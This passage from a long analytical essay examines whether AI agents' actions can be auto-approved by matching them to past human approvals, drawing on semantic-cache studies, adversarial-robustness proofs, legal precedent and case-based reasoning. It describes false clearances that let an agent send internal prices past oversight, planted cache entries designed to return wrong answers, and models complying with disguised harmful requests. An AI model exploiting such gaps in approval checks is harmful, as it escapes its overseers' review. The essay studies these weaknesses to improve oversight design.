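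Zhang and colleagues found much higher error rates on three public sets of prompts. At a threshold of 0.90, the share of matches that were valid was 15.8 percent for 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 14.2 percent for 60,000 search queries, and 53.3 percent for 45,000 classification prompts. They counted a match as valid only if the benchmark had put both prompts in the same group, which may be stricter than the judgment that Zou and colleagues used. The embedding models also differed, and a score of 0.90 can be high for one model and ordinary for another. A developer who copies a threshold from another system therefore can't assume the error rate will be the same.

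These percentages are not rates of false clearance, because someone who asks about Everett and gets an answer about Turing always has the wrong answer, whereas an email that differs from the approved one may still be fine to send. If a careful reviewer would accept 97 percent of an agent's outputs, a matcher that picked outputs at random would make false clearances only 3 percent of the time. Premise 3 can therefore be true just because relevant differences are rare among all outputs, even if similarity contributes nothing. To find out whether the comparison helps, a developer would have to check whether matching outputs have relevant differences less often than other outputs from the same tool. The cache results give reason to doubt that a high embedding score alone lowers the rate much when the differences are in a name, a date or a single word.

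### When the right answer changes and the classifier's doesn't

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same difficulty some years earlier. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier fail. Most of the early research dealt with changes too small for a person to notice that still flip the classifier's answer, and developers responded by training classifiers to ignore small changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined the opposite failure, invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the alteration changes what the image shows but the classifier's answer stays the same. In one example, people read a handwritten 3 as a 5 after a change to 20 pixels, but classifiers that are too tolerant of change still label it a 3.

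A matcher that clears the email with the price list fails in the same way. The reviewer's decision would change, while the matcher's doesn't.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that the two failures trade off against each other whenever the measure of distance disagrees with human judgment. Write O(x) for the label a person would give to image x. A distance is aligned with human judgment if, for every x, each image with the same label is closer to x than each image with a different one:

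dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

Suppose this fails for some x. Then some image x₁ with the same label as x is farther from x than x₂, the closest image with a different label. The developer has to choose a radius within which the classifier must always give the same answer as for x. If the radius excludes x₂, it also excludes x₁, and the classifier may get x₁ wrong. If the radius includes x₁, it also includes x₂, and the classifier mislabels x₂. Choosing a similarity threshold for a cache poses the same problem.

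They also show that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task. With such a distance, one labeled example of each digit would be enough to classify every new image correctly, because the closest example would, by the definition of alignment, always have the right label. Similarly, a perfect similarity measure for approvals would need only one approved and one rejected output to decide every future case correctly. The measure could then fully replace the reviewer, and the store of past decisions would add almost nothing.

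The proof is about perfect performance, so it doesn't rule out a measure that works well enough for one narrow task. Unlike the classifiers in the proof, a matcher can send anything outside the radius to a person, so a developer can choose a small radius and accept extra prompts instead of wrong answers. But the safe radius is different for each precedent. An approved email with a public brochure attached might still be safe after a complete rewording but not after a change of one file name, and nobody can find the limit without judging some of the outputs near it.

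To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to read altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For 55 of the 100 images in one set, at least 70 percent of the readers agreed on a new digit. On the images that most readers saw as a new digit, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 80 percent of the time. Five classifiers designed to withstand small changes agreed with people only 27 to 58 percent of the time, because their greater tolerance of meaningless changes had made them worse at noticing when the digit changed.

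One classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 percent of the test images, no change up to a certain size could alter its answer. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand within that size, and the classifier agreed with the human readers on only 12 percent of them. The proof was correct, but an unchanged answer is only sure to stay correct if changes of that size never turn one digit into another, and some did. A guarantee that every cleared output is within some distance of an approved one would have the same weakness.

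Handwritten digits are much simpler than emails or commands. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no one had yet trained strongly robust classifiers on any other images. In 2022 Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans reported a similar effect in language. Training language models to ignore harmless changes of wording could make them more likely to miss changes that altered the correct answer. One of their tasks was judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is close to what a matcher does. They also found that training on both kinds of change together made the models more resistant to both. So the trade-off is strict for a fixed measure of distance, but a developer with examples of relevant differences can train a better measure.

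### Whether better embeddings would close the gap

The work by Chen, Ji and Evans gives some support to an obvious reply to all this evidence, which is that embeddings will improve. Zhang and colleagues explain what improvement would have to achieve. Let X be the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer, Z the embeddings of the two questions, and Y whether the match is valid. If the text contains information about validity that the embeddings lack, then

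I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z) < I(Y; X),

where I(Y; Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about Y. A cleverer way of comparing two embeddings can make better use of what they contain, but it can't recover what the embedding model discarded. The inequality doesn't say how much that is, and a better embedding model could discard less.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the loss by training classifiers to spot invalid matches. For the test, they wrote stored entries designed to match ordinary questions but return wrong answers, and they allowed each classifier to reject about 5 percent of valid matches. A classifier given only the two embeddings caught 61.5 percent of the bad entries. One that also received an embedding of the stored answer caught 76.3 percent. A third, which used measurements from separate parts of the stored text and from the answer, caught 96.7 percent, so much of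 the information missing from the embeddings was still in the text.

Using several embedding models at once helped little. When a match had to score well under three different models, the check caught 31.3 percent of the bad entries in one group and 36.1 percent in another. Raising the threshold for one model caught 24.0 and 37.2 percent, respectively. The three models seem to have had much the same blind spots, probably because their developers trained them all to place texts with similar meanings close together.

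A developer could instead train an embedding on approvals and refusals, so that outputs a reviewer would treat differently end up far apart. This might work well for a company that has many careful decisions about one kind of output. But the embedding's accuracy would come from what it had learned about the reviewer's reasons, so it would depend less on any particular past approval as it matched the reviewer's decisions more closely. It would also need many refusals to learn from, and these are scarce in records where people approve 97 percent of requests.

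### Whether a second check would

The other common reply is to use similarity only to find a candidate, and have a second check decide whether the match is good. Rathore and colleagues did this at PayPal. After the embedding filter, their software compares the two questions' names, regions, dates, type of analysis and direction (growth or decline), and checks whether the stored answer is out of date. It returns that answer only if every check passes. The checks rejected all 146 of the confusable questions, accepted 47 of the 54 rephrasings, and added about 20 milliseconds.

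That is a very good result, but the test favored the checks. Rathore and colleagues had studied how business questions go wrong, designed the checks around four types of error, and then filled the test mainly with those types. Each check caught some errors that all the others missed, so a new type of difference might get past all of them. An email agent with equivalent rules for recipient, date and subject would still send the internal price list if it had no rule about attachments.

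A language model can judge matches without a separate rule for each type of difference. Zhang and colleagues gave one the text of the stored and new questions and asked whether the match was valid. With about 5 percent of valid matches rejected, as before, the model caught 72.3 and 69.5 percent of the bad entries in two groups, and all of those in a third, more conspicuous group. It took 4.4 seconds per match, which is far too slow for a cache meant to save time but hardly matters when the alternative is waiting for a person to answer a prompt.

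Suppose a matcher clears 100 outputs, 10 of them wrongly, and a second model then checks them as well as it did the two harder groups. The second model would stop about 7 of the 10 bad outputs and send 4 or 5 good ones to a person. Among the outputs that still went through, the share cleared wrongly would fall from 10 percent to a little over 3 percent. That is a large improvement for a small number of extra prompts, and a stronger model might do better. But the bad entries in the test were made deliberately, so the figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

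The check that Zhang and colleagues recommend works well on planted entries but poorly on ordinary mismatches. It compares shortened versions of the stored question with the new question to find out whether the stored one contains an extra part that influenced the answer. It caught 82.0 to 98.2 percent of the planted entries, depending on the group, and added at most about a tenth of a millisecond. On the ordinary LMArena prompts, where 84.2 percent of matches were invalid, it rejected 30.6 percent of all matches. By these figures, about 78 percent of the remaining matches were still invalid. On the search queries, it rejected only 3.5 percent of matches, although about 86 percent were invalid. Zhang and colleagues designed the check to find planted additions, and most ordinary mismatches, such as one name in place of another, don't have that form.

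Language models also give inconsistent answers in unclear cases, where a second opinion would be most useful. Yan had the model label 10 difficult tools and 10 clear ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels varied for 5 of the difficult ones. In a simulation where users had forbidden a type of action, the model's labels let through 14 percent of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending the labels that the model rated as low-confidence to the user reduced this only to 11 percent, because the model rated most of its mistakes as high-confidence.

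Neither a better embedding nor a second model can use information that the software never gives it, such as the contents of an attachment. A second model that reads the attached file can catch the price list, but it does not need a precedent to do so, because it can check whether the email sends internal prices to a customer. More simply, the software could store a hash of the brochure the manager approved and require every later attachment to have the same hash. The price list would then fail to match regardless of its filename or the email's wording, but next year's brochure would also fail and need a new approval.

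## How courts and case-based reasoning find a relevant difference

A stored hash stops the price list only because a developer thought of attachments in advance. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, also decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, but the later judge, who can see the new case, decides which differences matter. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have turned parts of this practice into software and formal models. The models are exact enough to work out what a past approval would and wouldn't settle about the fourth brochure email.

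### What binds in a precedent

Courts often have to follow an earlier decision they think was wrong, whereas a person who regrets yesterday's decision can decide differently today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the way it was reached gives good reason to think it correct, and practical authority if later decision makers must follow it even when they think it was a mistake. Common-law decisions have practical authority over lower courts, and often over the same court in later cases.

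The argument for reuse treats an approval as theoretical authority, meaning evidence that similar outputs are acceptable. A matcher gives the approval practical authority, because it clears any matching output whether or not the earlier decision was sound. The usual reasons for giving court decisions practical authority apply poorly to approvals. One reason is that people plan their affairs around court decisions, but nobody plans around an email being cleared. Another is that it is unfair to treat two people in the same legal position differently, but emails have no claim to equal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even for courts, consistency doesn't justify repeating a wrong decision.

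A judgment typically sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling, and the outcome. The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, which is roughly the ruling together with the facts it depends on. Courts rarely state it in a fixed form, so later courts have to work it out from the whole text. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the House of Lords held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though they had no contract. The ruling might cover drinks, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure someone if carelessly made. Later courts rely mainly on the reasoning to decide which of these the court meant. The facts also guide them as an example of the ruling, although Caputo (2026) warns in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*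 that a ruling is hard to separate from its facts.

A record of a clicked prompt contains the outcome and some of the facts but none of the reasoning, so it can't show whether the sales manager approved one email, a type of email or a purpose.

A later court can also decline to follow a precedent that seems to cover its case. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a husband returning to his job in Ceylon promised his wife £30 a month while she stayed in England for her health. The marriage later broke down and she sued for the money. The English Court of Appeal ruled against her because spouses don't normally intend such arrangements to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), a husband promised his wife £40 a month and signed a note promising her the house once she paid off the mortgage. She paid it off, but he refused to transfer the house, and the same court ruled for her.

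The Court of Appeal generally has to follow its own decisions, so it couldn't reject *Balfour*. Instead it distinguished the case, meaning that it declined to follow *Balfour* because the new case differed in a relevant way. The Balfours were on good terms when they made their arrangement, whereas Mr. Merritt had already left his wife for another woman. Couples who are separating bargain carefully and expect the terms to bind. A matcher that compared the parties, the promise and the monthly payment would have rated the cases nearly identical and produced a ruling against Mrs. Merritt.

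A court must either follow a precedent or distinguish it, and the law puts two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old outcome in the old case. "Spouses' domestic promises don't bind, unless the couple has separated" stays within both limits, because it adds a condition to the old rule and Mrs. Balfour would still lose.

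### Rules, narrower rules, or reasons

Legal theorists disagree about what makes distinguishing legitimate. Larry Alexander holds that a court lays down a rule, which later courts must either apply to every case it covers or overrule. On this view, a court that "distinguishes" a case within the rule is overruling part of the rule. Joseph Raz also thinks that precedents lay down rules, but he thinks later courts may narrow them within the two formal limits above.

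Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, finds the power Raz describes hard to explain. A rule is meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, which makes decisions predictable, and a power to add exceptions undermines that. It is even stranger that lower courts have this power over rules laid down by courts they cannot overrule. Lawyers also usually think that distinguishing a case leaves the law unchanged, because a competent reader already knew that the earlier ruling had unstated exceptions.

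In Lamond's own account, a precedent records a court's judgment that certain facts justified its decision and that nothing else in the case outweighed them. Later courts must treat that judgment as correct, so they can't refuse to follow it because of a fact that the earlier court already had before it. They can depart from it if a new fact changes the balance of reasons.

One difficulty with this account is that a judge who thinks the precedent was wrong could point to any trivial new fact and say that it changes the balance. Lamond replies that the new fact must make a better case against the earlier outcome than the old facts did on their own. If the first case was about a painting and the second is about a house, the judge has to show why houses deserve different treatment. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons when they have to measure from a decision they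 believe was mistaken.

Suppose the sales manager approved the first email with the note "fine, the brochure is public", and the fourth email attaches both the brochure and the internal prices. If the note laid down a rule that emails with the public brochure may go to customers, the rule covers the fourth email, and the manager can stop it only by changing the rule. Using the power Raz describes, the manager could narrow the rule to emails with nothing internal attached. On Lamond's account, the manager decided only that the brochure being public outweighed the recipient being outside the company. The manager was never asked whether internal prices could be sent, so software that clears the fourth email because of the first approval is making that decision itself.

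Auto-approval by match is closest to Alexander's account, except that the rule was written by the developer who chose the matcher, not the reviewer who made the decision. Rules let people know in advance what will be allowed, and a fixed rule prevents bad comparisons in later cases. But these advantages require a rule that people can read. A user can work out what `git * main` will clear, but hardly anyone could say in advance which emails will have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to an approved one.

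### The step that a matcher skips

Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician whose new patient reminds them of one they saw two weeks earlier. If the reminder came from important symptoms rather than hair color, the physician can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment as a guide.

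They divide the process into a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse their information to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposed solution, by testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to be useful for later problems.

The third step tests the retrieved solution, because it may be wrong for the new case. This can mean applying it in the real world, running it in a model, or showing it to a teacher. The solution counts as confirmed only if it passes. If it fails, the system stores the reason so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

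A matcher retrieves a precedent, reuses its decision by copying the word "approved" to the new output, and lets the output through. Some systems, such as mem7, also retain the result. None of these steps tests whether "approved" was the right answer for the new output. AURA comes closer, since it has a model or a person rescore the circumstances that differ, but this only adapts the old decision, which is part of the reuse step, and leaves the adapted answer unchecked.

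Developers have a reason to leave revision out. The obvious teacher is the human reviewer, whose time auto-approval is supposed to save. Testing in the real world means sending the email, and if it contains the price list, finding out afterwards is too late. Revision is much easier when the software can undo the action. A coding agent can edit a separate copy of a project, run the project's tests and discard the edit if they fail. The tests can miss errors in a change they don't cover, but unlike a match with a past output, they give evidence about the new output itself.

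Some simple forms of case-based reasoning also copy the answer of the nearest stored example. Aamodt and Plaza say they make up for their lack of background knowledge with a large number of examples. This works when there are enough examples of each answer and someone has checked them. Approval records are poorly suited to this method because they contain few refusals and include prompts that the approver didn't read.

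Other early systems stored more than the answer. CASEY, which diagnosed heart failure, kept the causal explanation for each diagnosis along with the patient's symptoms. PROTOS, built by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, linked each case to others that differed from it in only one or a few features. An approval store built like PROTOS would link the brochure email to a rejected email that differed only in its attachment, so anyone who retrieved one would also see the other.

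### Arguing from factors

The systems that followed legal practice most closely were HYPO, developed by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley in the 1980s, and CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed from it in the 1990s to teach law students to argue. Both deal with American trade secret disputes. CATO describes each case by its factors, such as the secret's owner having taken security measures, which favors the owner, or having disclosed the secret to outsiders, which favors the accused.

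Both systems generate the arguments that good lawyers would make for each side, without deciding who wins. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out the permitted moves. In CATO, a side may cite a precedent with the outcome it wants if the precedent and the new case share at least one factor in that side's favor. The other side can answer with a precedent that went the opposite way, or it can distinguish the cited one by naming either a factor that supported the old outcome and is missing from the new case, or a new factor that supports the opposite outcome.

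Prakken's example has two precedents. In the first, the accused had obtained the secret by deception and the owner had taken security measures. The owner won, although the information was available elsewhere and the owner had disclosed it to outsiders. In the second, the accused had bribed one of the owner's employees but won because the information was available elsewhere and the owner had disclosed it. In the new case, the accused bribed an employee and the owner had taken security measures, but the owner had also disclosed the secret, and competitors could work it out by taking the product apart.

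Neither precedent settles the dispute. The owner cites the first because it involved security measures, as this case does. The accused replies that there was no deception this time and that the product can be reverse-engineered. The accused cites the second precedent because it involved disclosure, as this case does. The owner replies that this time there were security measures and the information wasn't available elsewhere.

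A matcher would still decide the case. With Tversky's formula, equal weights and α = β = ½, the new case scores 0 against the first precedent and 0.5 against the second, so the accused would win. That result depends entirely on the weights. Prakken proves that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from a new case in ways that matter to the argument, neither list of differences contains the other. Neither precedent is therefore closer unless someone decides how much each difference weighs.

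CATO's moves also ignore some differences, which an ordinary similarity score can't do. Write X⁺ for the factors in an approved output that favor approval, X⁻ for the factors against it, and Y⁺ and Y⁻ for the same in a new output. The differences that a critic could use to distinguish the precedent are

Δ = (X⁺ \ Y⁺) ∪ (Y⁻ \ X⁻).

The first part of Δ contains factors that supported the earlier approval and are now missing, and the second contains new factors against approval. If the approved email went to a customer and the new one goes to a colleague, a factor against approval is gone. This difference makes the two emails less similar but strengthens the case for approval, so Δ is still empty.

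### What an approval settles

HYPO and CATO produce arguments, but they don't determine when a past decision leaves a later court no choice. John Horty's reason model, which builds on Lamond's account, supplies such a test. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines a case as

c = ⟨X, R, s⟩,

where X is the set of factors present, s is the decision, and R is the reason for it. R contains only factors that are present in the case and favor the decision. For an approval, then, R ⊆ X⁺.

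A reviewer who approves an output for reason R has judged that R outweighs all the factors against approval in that case. It follows that R also outweighs any smaller selection of those factors, and that R with further approval factors added does so too. Let U <_c V mean that V outweighs U according to c. If c is an approval, U is a set of factors against approval and V is a set of factors for it, then

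U <_c V exactly when U ⊆ X⁻ and R ⊆ V.

For a refusal, the two kinds of factor swap roles. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it implies both U < V and V < U for some U and V. A new decision is permissible if adding it and its reason to a consistent collection keeps the collection consistent. Approval is required if no reason available in the new case would make refusal permissible.

The result model does without R. It requires approval of a new output only if

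X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻,

that is, only if Δ is empty. The new output must have every factor for approval that the precedent had, and no factor against approval that the precedent lacked. A matcher that clears outputs only when this test is met practices a fortiori reuse: every recorded difference makes the new case at least as strong for approval as the old one.

The brochure emails have four factors:

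- a1: the email uses the standard sales wording (for approval)
- a2: it has a public document attached (for approval)
- d1: the recipient is outside the company (against)
- d2: internal prices are attached (against)

If we leave the wording aside at first, the approved email has X = {a2, d1}. The manager approved it because the attachment was public, so R = {a2}. The approval implies {d1} < {a2}, meaning that a public attachment outweighs an outside recipient.

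The fourth email attaches the price list as well as the brochure, so Y = {a2, d1, d2}. If the manager refuses it because the recipient is outside the company, the refusal implies {a2} < {d1}, which contradicts the earlier approval. If the manager refuses it because of the prices, the refusal implies {a2} < {d2} and {a2} < {d1, d2}. Neither contradicts the first approval, which established only that a2 outweighs d1, not that it outweighs any set containing d2, so the manager may refuse. The model would also permit approval, which would add the judgment that a2 outweighs d1 and d2 together. Because the precedent allows either decision, someone has to make it.

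Now suppose the software has no field for internal prices. The fourth email is unchanged, but its record is now {a2, d1}. Only d1 still counts against approval, and refusing because of d1 would be inconsistent with the precedent, so approval is required. The result model gives the same answer because the two emails have identical recorded factors. This approval is a false clearance, even though the earlier approval was correct and the reasoning from it was valid.

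This can happen with any set of fields. If F is the set of factors that the software records, it compares the outputs only on Δ ∩ F. It clears an output when Δ ∩ F is empty, and that clearance is false if Δ contains a relevant difference outside F. Stricter tests on the recorded factors don't help, because their results don't depend on anything outside F.

Adding the wording back shows how the two models differ. The precedent is now {a1, a2, d1}, and the reason is still {a2}.

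| New email | Recorded factors | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same email to another customer | a1, a2, d1 | approval required | approval required |
| Same email to a colleague | a1, a2 | approval required | approval required |
| Same brochure, new wording, customer | a2, d1 | approval required | may refuse |
| Brochure and price list, customer | a1, a2, d1, d2 | may refuse | may refuse |
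| Same, but no field for d2 | a1, a2, d1 | approval required | approval required |

The reason model clears the reworded brochure email and leaves the price list for the manager, a distinction no embedding threshold could make. It can do this because the manager gave a reason that didn't mention wording. When someone only clicks "allow", there is no R to use. A cautious system then assumes that every factor in favor of the output was necessary, so it sets R = X⁺. Horty proved that under this assumption the reason model gives the same answers as the result model. Approvals recorded without reasons therefore support a fortiori reuse at most.

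Even stated reasons may constrain later courts less than they seem to. Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by deciding that its ruling depended on a fact the earlier court didn't mention. Under the English doctrine of common employment, for example, employers weren't liable when one employee injured another. Mullins notes that before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords confined the older cases to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins shows that if later courts may do this freely, they can expand every stated reason until it includes all the facts that favored the decision, which makes the reason model equivalent to the result model.

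Mullins regards such narrowing as a limited form of overruling, different in kind from distinguishing. Distinguishing a case adds a new judgment and leaves the old one in place, while narrowing removes something the old case had settled. A company might want to apply the same distinction when deciding what its reviewers can do. Any reviewer could reasonably refuse an email because of a factor that was absent before, but only the manager who gave a reason, or someone more senior, should be able to restrict that reason later.

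### Absent, or never checked

An empty field can mean either that the email contained no internal prices or that nobody checked for them. Prakken points out that the result model doesn't distinguish between these. In a trade secrets case, the absence of the factor "disclosed" might mean that the owner told no outsiders, or that the court had no information about whether the owner did.

The closed-world assumption treats whatever isn't recorded as false. One possible repair to the model is to write this assumption into it, so that a missing factor against approval becomes a factor for approval ("no internal prices"). Prakken proves that this never changes which outcomes are required under the result model. It can change them under the reason model, because a factor that was left out of the stated reason may become a new objection when it is missing from a later case.

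The assumption is also wrong for some factors. Mullins gives the example of bribery, which counts against someone accused of stealing a trade secret, although not having bribed anyone doesn't count in that person's favor. For CATO, Aleven therefore decided factor by factor whether the assumption applied. Rissland and Ashley were stricter, and would count an absence as a factor only if judges had said in some case that it mattered.

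For approvals, the safe way to treat an unknown factor depends on whether it belongs to the approved output or the new one. Suppose nobody opened the attachment in either the approved email or the new one. The software should treat the approved email as having contained no internal prices, so the manager never accepted that risk, and the new email as containing them. Then d2 appears in Δ and the new email goes to the manager. If the software instead recorded "attachment not examined" as an ordinary factor against approval, both emails would have that factor and would still match. Factors for approval need the opposite treatment, so the software would treat an unknown one as present in the precedent and missing from the new email.

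The drawback of this rule is that any unknown in the new output on a field that matters leads to a prompt. But developers can reduce prompts by having the software examine more, for example by opening attachments, as well as by loosening the match.

### Who looks for the difference

Mrs. Merritt's lawyers had every reason to look for differences between her marriage and the Balfours'. In an ordinary lawsuit, each precedent that helps one side harms the other, so someone who has read the file gains by showing that the case is different. Lawyers can also argue that any fact in evidence matters, even one no court has considered, because they aren't confined to a list of factors.

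When an agent proposes an email, nobody has the role of pointing out how it differs from past approvals. The agent describes its own action, the user wants the task finished, and the developer wants fewer prompts. The company would suffer if the prices got out, but the manager who could speak for it sees the email only if it fails to match a past approval.

Courts sometimes hear only one side, for instance when someone asks for an urgent order before the opponent can be told. The American Bar Association's model rules then require lawyers to disclose every material fact they know, including unhelpful ones. The judge can punish a lawyer who hides something, and the absent side can later ask the court to cancel the order. An agent describing a tool call has no comparable duty, and if it sends a customer a price list, a later reversal can't undo the disclosure.

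A developer could use a second language model as the opponent and have it find the best argument for refusal. The model could identify a difference that a fixed set of fields leaves out. It would need access to the attachment and the user's instructions. It would also have little material for one of CATO's two replies, citing precedents for the other side, because approval records contain few refusals.

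A model whose job is to object will also object to nearly every email, so a person or another model would have to decide which objections matter. Lamond's condition could serve as the test: an objection must rest on something new, and that difference must make the case for refusal stronger than it was for the approved output. "The recipient is outside the company" fails the first part because the manager had already accepted that. "The customer's name is longer" fails the second because a longer name is no reason to refuse. A model applying this test might still be influenced by the word "approved" in the record, as some models were in experiments on refund and warranty requests reported in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

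Legal argument is also slow and expensive, and courts hear it only in disputes that someone thought worth bringing. Most cases are decided by establishing what happened, and they create no precedent. Arguing both sides of every file search a coding agent makes would be impractical, so an artificial opponent makes more sense for the minority of actions that can do lasting harm, such as sending, deleting or paying.

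### No list of factors is ever complete

The price list got through because there was no field for d2. Adding one would stop that email, but a critic can always think of another difference. The brochure might be public in one country and still confidential in another, the customer might be suing the company, or the email might be the fifth that day to the same person. The critic concludes that if every list leaves something out, comparing factors can't justify clearing anything.

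Adding fields reduces false clearances. Under a fortiori reuse, an added field can only block more outputs, so the accepted set gets smaller or stays the same. But fewer harmless outputs clear too. Suppose each field independently has a 2 percent chance of counting against a routine output when it is compared with its precedent. With 5 fields, about 90 percent of routine outputs still clear (0.98⁵). With 20 fields, about 67 percent do, and with 100 fields, only 13 percent. A list long enough to satisfy the critic would therefore bring back most of the approval prompts.

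Some of the missing information is about degree. The factor "outside recipient" applies equally to one customer and to 5,000. HYPO represented degree with dimensions, which are features with ordered values, such as the number of outsiders to whom the owner had disclosed the secret. Under the result model with dimensions, an approval for one recipient doesn't require approval for 5,000, because the case for approving the new output is weaker in that respect. Prakken notes that it is often hard to say whether a particular value favors one side or the other. His own version requires knowing only which direction favors approval, so it can treat more recipients as weakening the case without anyone deciding at what number they become an objection.

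A reason can also set a limit beyond the facts of its own case. In one of Prakken's examples, a court decides whether someone who moved abroad has changed their residence for tax purposes. The person had been away for 30 months, but the court ruled that 12 would have been enough. A later case with a stay of 24 months, and at least as large a share of income earned abroad, must then come out the same way. On the facts alone it could have gone differently, since 24 months is less than 30. In the same way, a manager who approves a mailing to 30 customers and adds that up to 100 would be fine also covers similar mailings to between 31 and 100 customers, which a click alone would leave open.

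Before any comparison starts, a person or program has to judge which factors apply, such as whether an attachment is "public", and that judgment can be wrong. How the factor is described matters as much here as it did for the snail in the bottle. "Public document attached" would be true of a competitor's brochure, a court filing against the company, or a newspaper article about its layoffs.

The critic is right that comparing recorded factors can't prove an output safe, but the third premise of the argument for reuse is only that matching outputs rarely have a relevant difference. An incomplete list of factors can meet that standard if the missing ones seldom matter for the outputs in question. A short list may be enough for an agent that can only send approved documents to existing customers. Human reviewers also work from incomplete lists and miss things.

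Reviewers can still notice a factor that was on nobody's list, as judges constantly do. Trade secret law works without a finished list of factors because a judge can recognize a new one in the case that first presents it. Software can partly imitate this. When a case included a feature that was new to PROTOS, the program prompted the user to explain how the feature related to its existing knowledge. Similarly, an email agent's matcher could refer an email to the manager the first time one had two attachments and every precedent had one. The matcher would have to count attachments to do this, but it wouldn't need any information about prices.

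## How language models use past cases to decide new ones

A system can also use a language model instead of a fixed matcher. The model receives the new output and a few past decisions, then judges whether those decisions still apply. Researchers first proposed this method to guide chatbots where written principles are too vague.

### Cases as a supplement to principles

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed building a store of cases deliberately, starting with legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. The researchers collected 33, including one from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to detailed advice citing particular laws, and which facts their judgment depended on. For the game company, these included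 whether any players were children and whether its advertisers also collected data. A language model then wrote variants of the question, changing one of these facts at a time. In the proposal's last step, members of the public would rate possible answers to each variant.

If people accepted detailed advice for a company whose players were all adults but not for one with child players, that pair of cases would show that age matters. The manager's three approved brochure emails include no such pair, so a model can't tell from them that the attachment mattered.

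Caputo argues for using cases because a model interprets a principle such as "be fair" through whatever associations it picked up in training, which makes its behavior in a new situation hard to predict. Decided cases give the principle some content, and people can agree on the outcome of a case even when they disagree about the reason. But Caputo also finds that the stored cases don't specify which similarities matter, apart from the few that the experts picked, so nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the old decisions. Adding examples until the important similarities become obvious could require cases covering almost every possible situation. Caputo would instead give the model both the cases and principles for comparing them.

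Some evidence suggests that short principles with cases work better than long rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two small open models to reason about harmful requests, using either detailed rules or brief principles with example cases. In one test with disguised harmful requests, the first model complied with 38.0 percent after training on rules and 30.5 percent after training on cases. For the second model, the figures were much closer, at 79.9 and 78.6 percent. Both models also answered harmless questions more often after training on cases than on rules. But these cases were worked examples of correct and incorrect behavior, whereas an approval record mostly contains outputs that someone approved.

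### Cases compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past decisions with written rules as guides to new decisions. Some of the decisions were about whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The others were ratings, on a five-point scale, of how toxic social media posts seemed to two groups of people with different experience of online abuse. A new decision counted as correct if it matched the one on record for that community or group.

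In their method, software first retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent, or as not applicable because of an important difference, which lawyers call distinguishing a case. Finally, the software works out the new decision from the decisions in the cases marked as precedents. When a language model does the marking, it gets each past case in a separate prompt, so its answer about one can't influence its answer about the next, and it never decides the new case.

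In four of the five groups, this method was significantly more accurate than applying the written guidelines. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people made the decisions and 20.8 to 32.9 points when models did. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are so lenient that the choice between rules and cases makes little difference.

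After marking the precedents, the human participants also made their own decisions, which didn't have to follow those precedents. In the same four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the rules, which suggests that reading the cases was not enough by itself. However, the experiment had only 95 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and on r/AmItheAsshole the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on the rules. The study did not test models this way because the cases would not all fit in one prompt.

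These results support reusing decisions where past decisions are the standard. Nobody has fully written down what a Reddit community will tolerate, so its earlier removals are a good guide to its next one. By contrast, whether an email discloses internal prices doesn't depend on what the manager approved before. The communities' records also contained both outcomes. If a store holds only approvals, the last step can never produce a refusal, and the model can at most find that no precedent applies.

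Models may also follow precedent more readily than experienced people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The model's decision depended strongly on whether the lower court had followed precedent, but not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern. However, the experiment didn't vary the facts of a past case separately from its recorded decision.

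### The recorded decision and the facts

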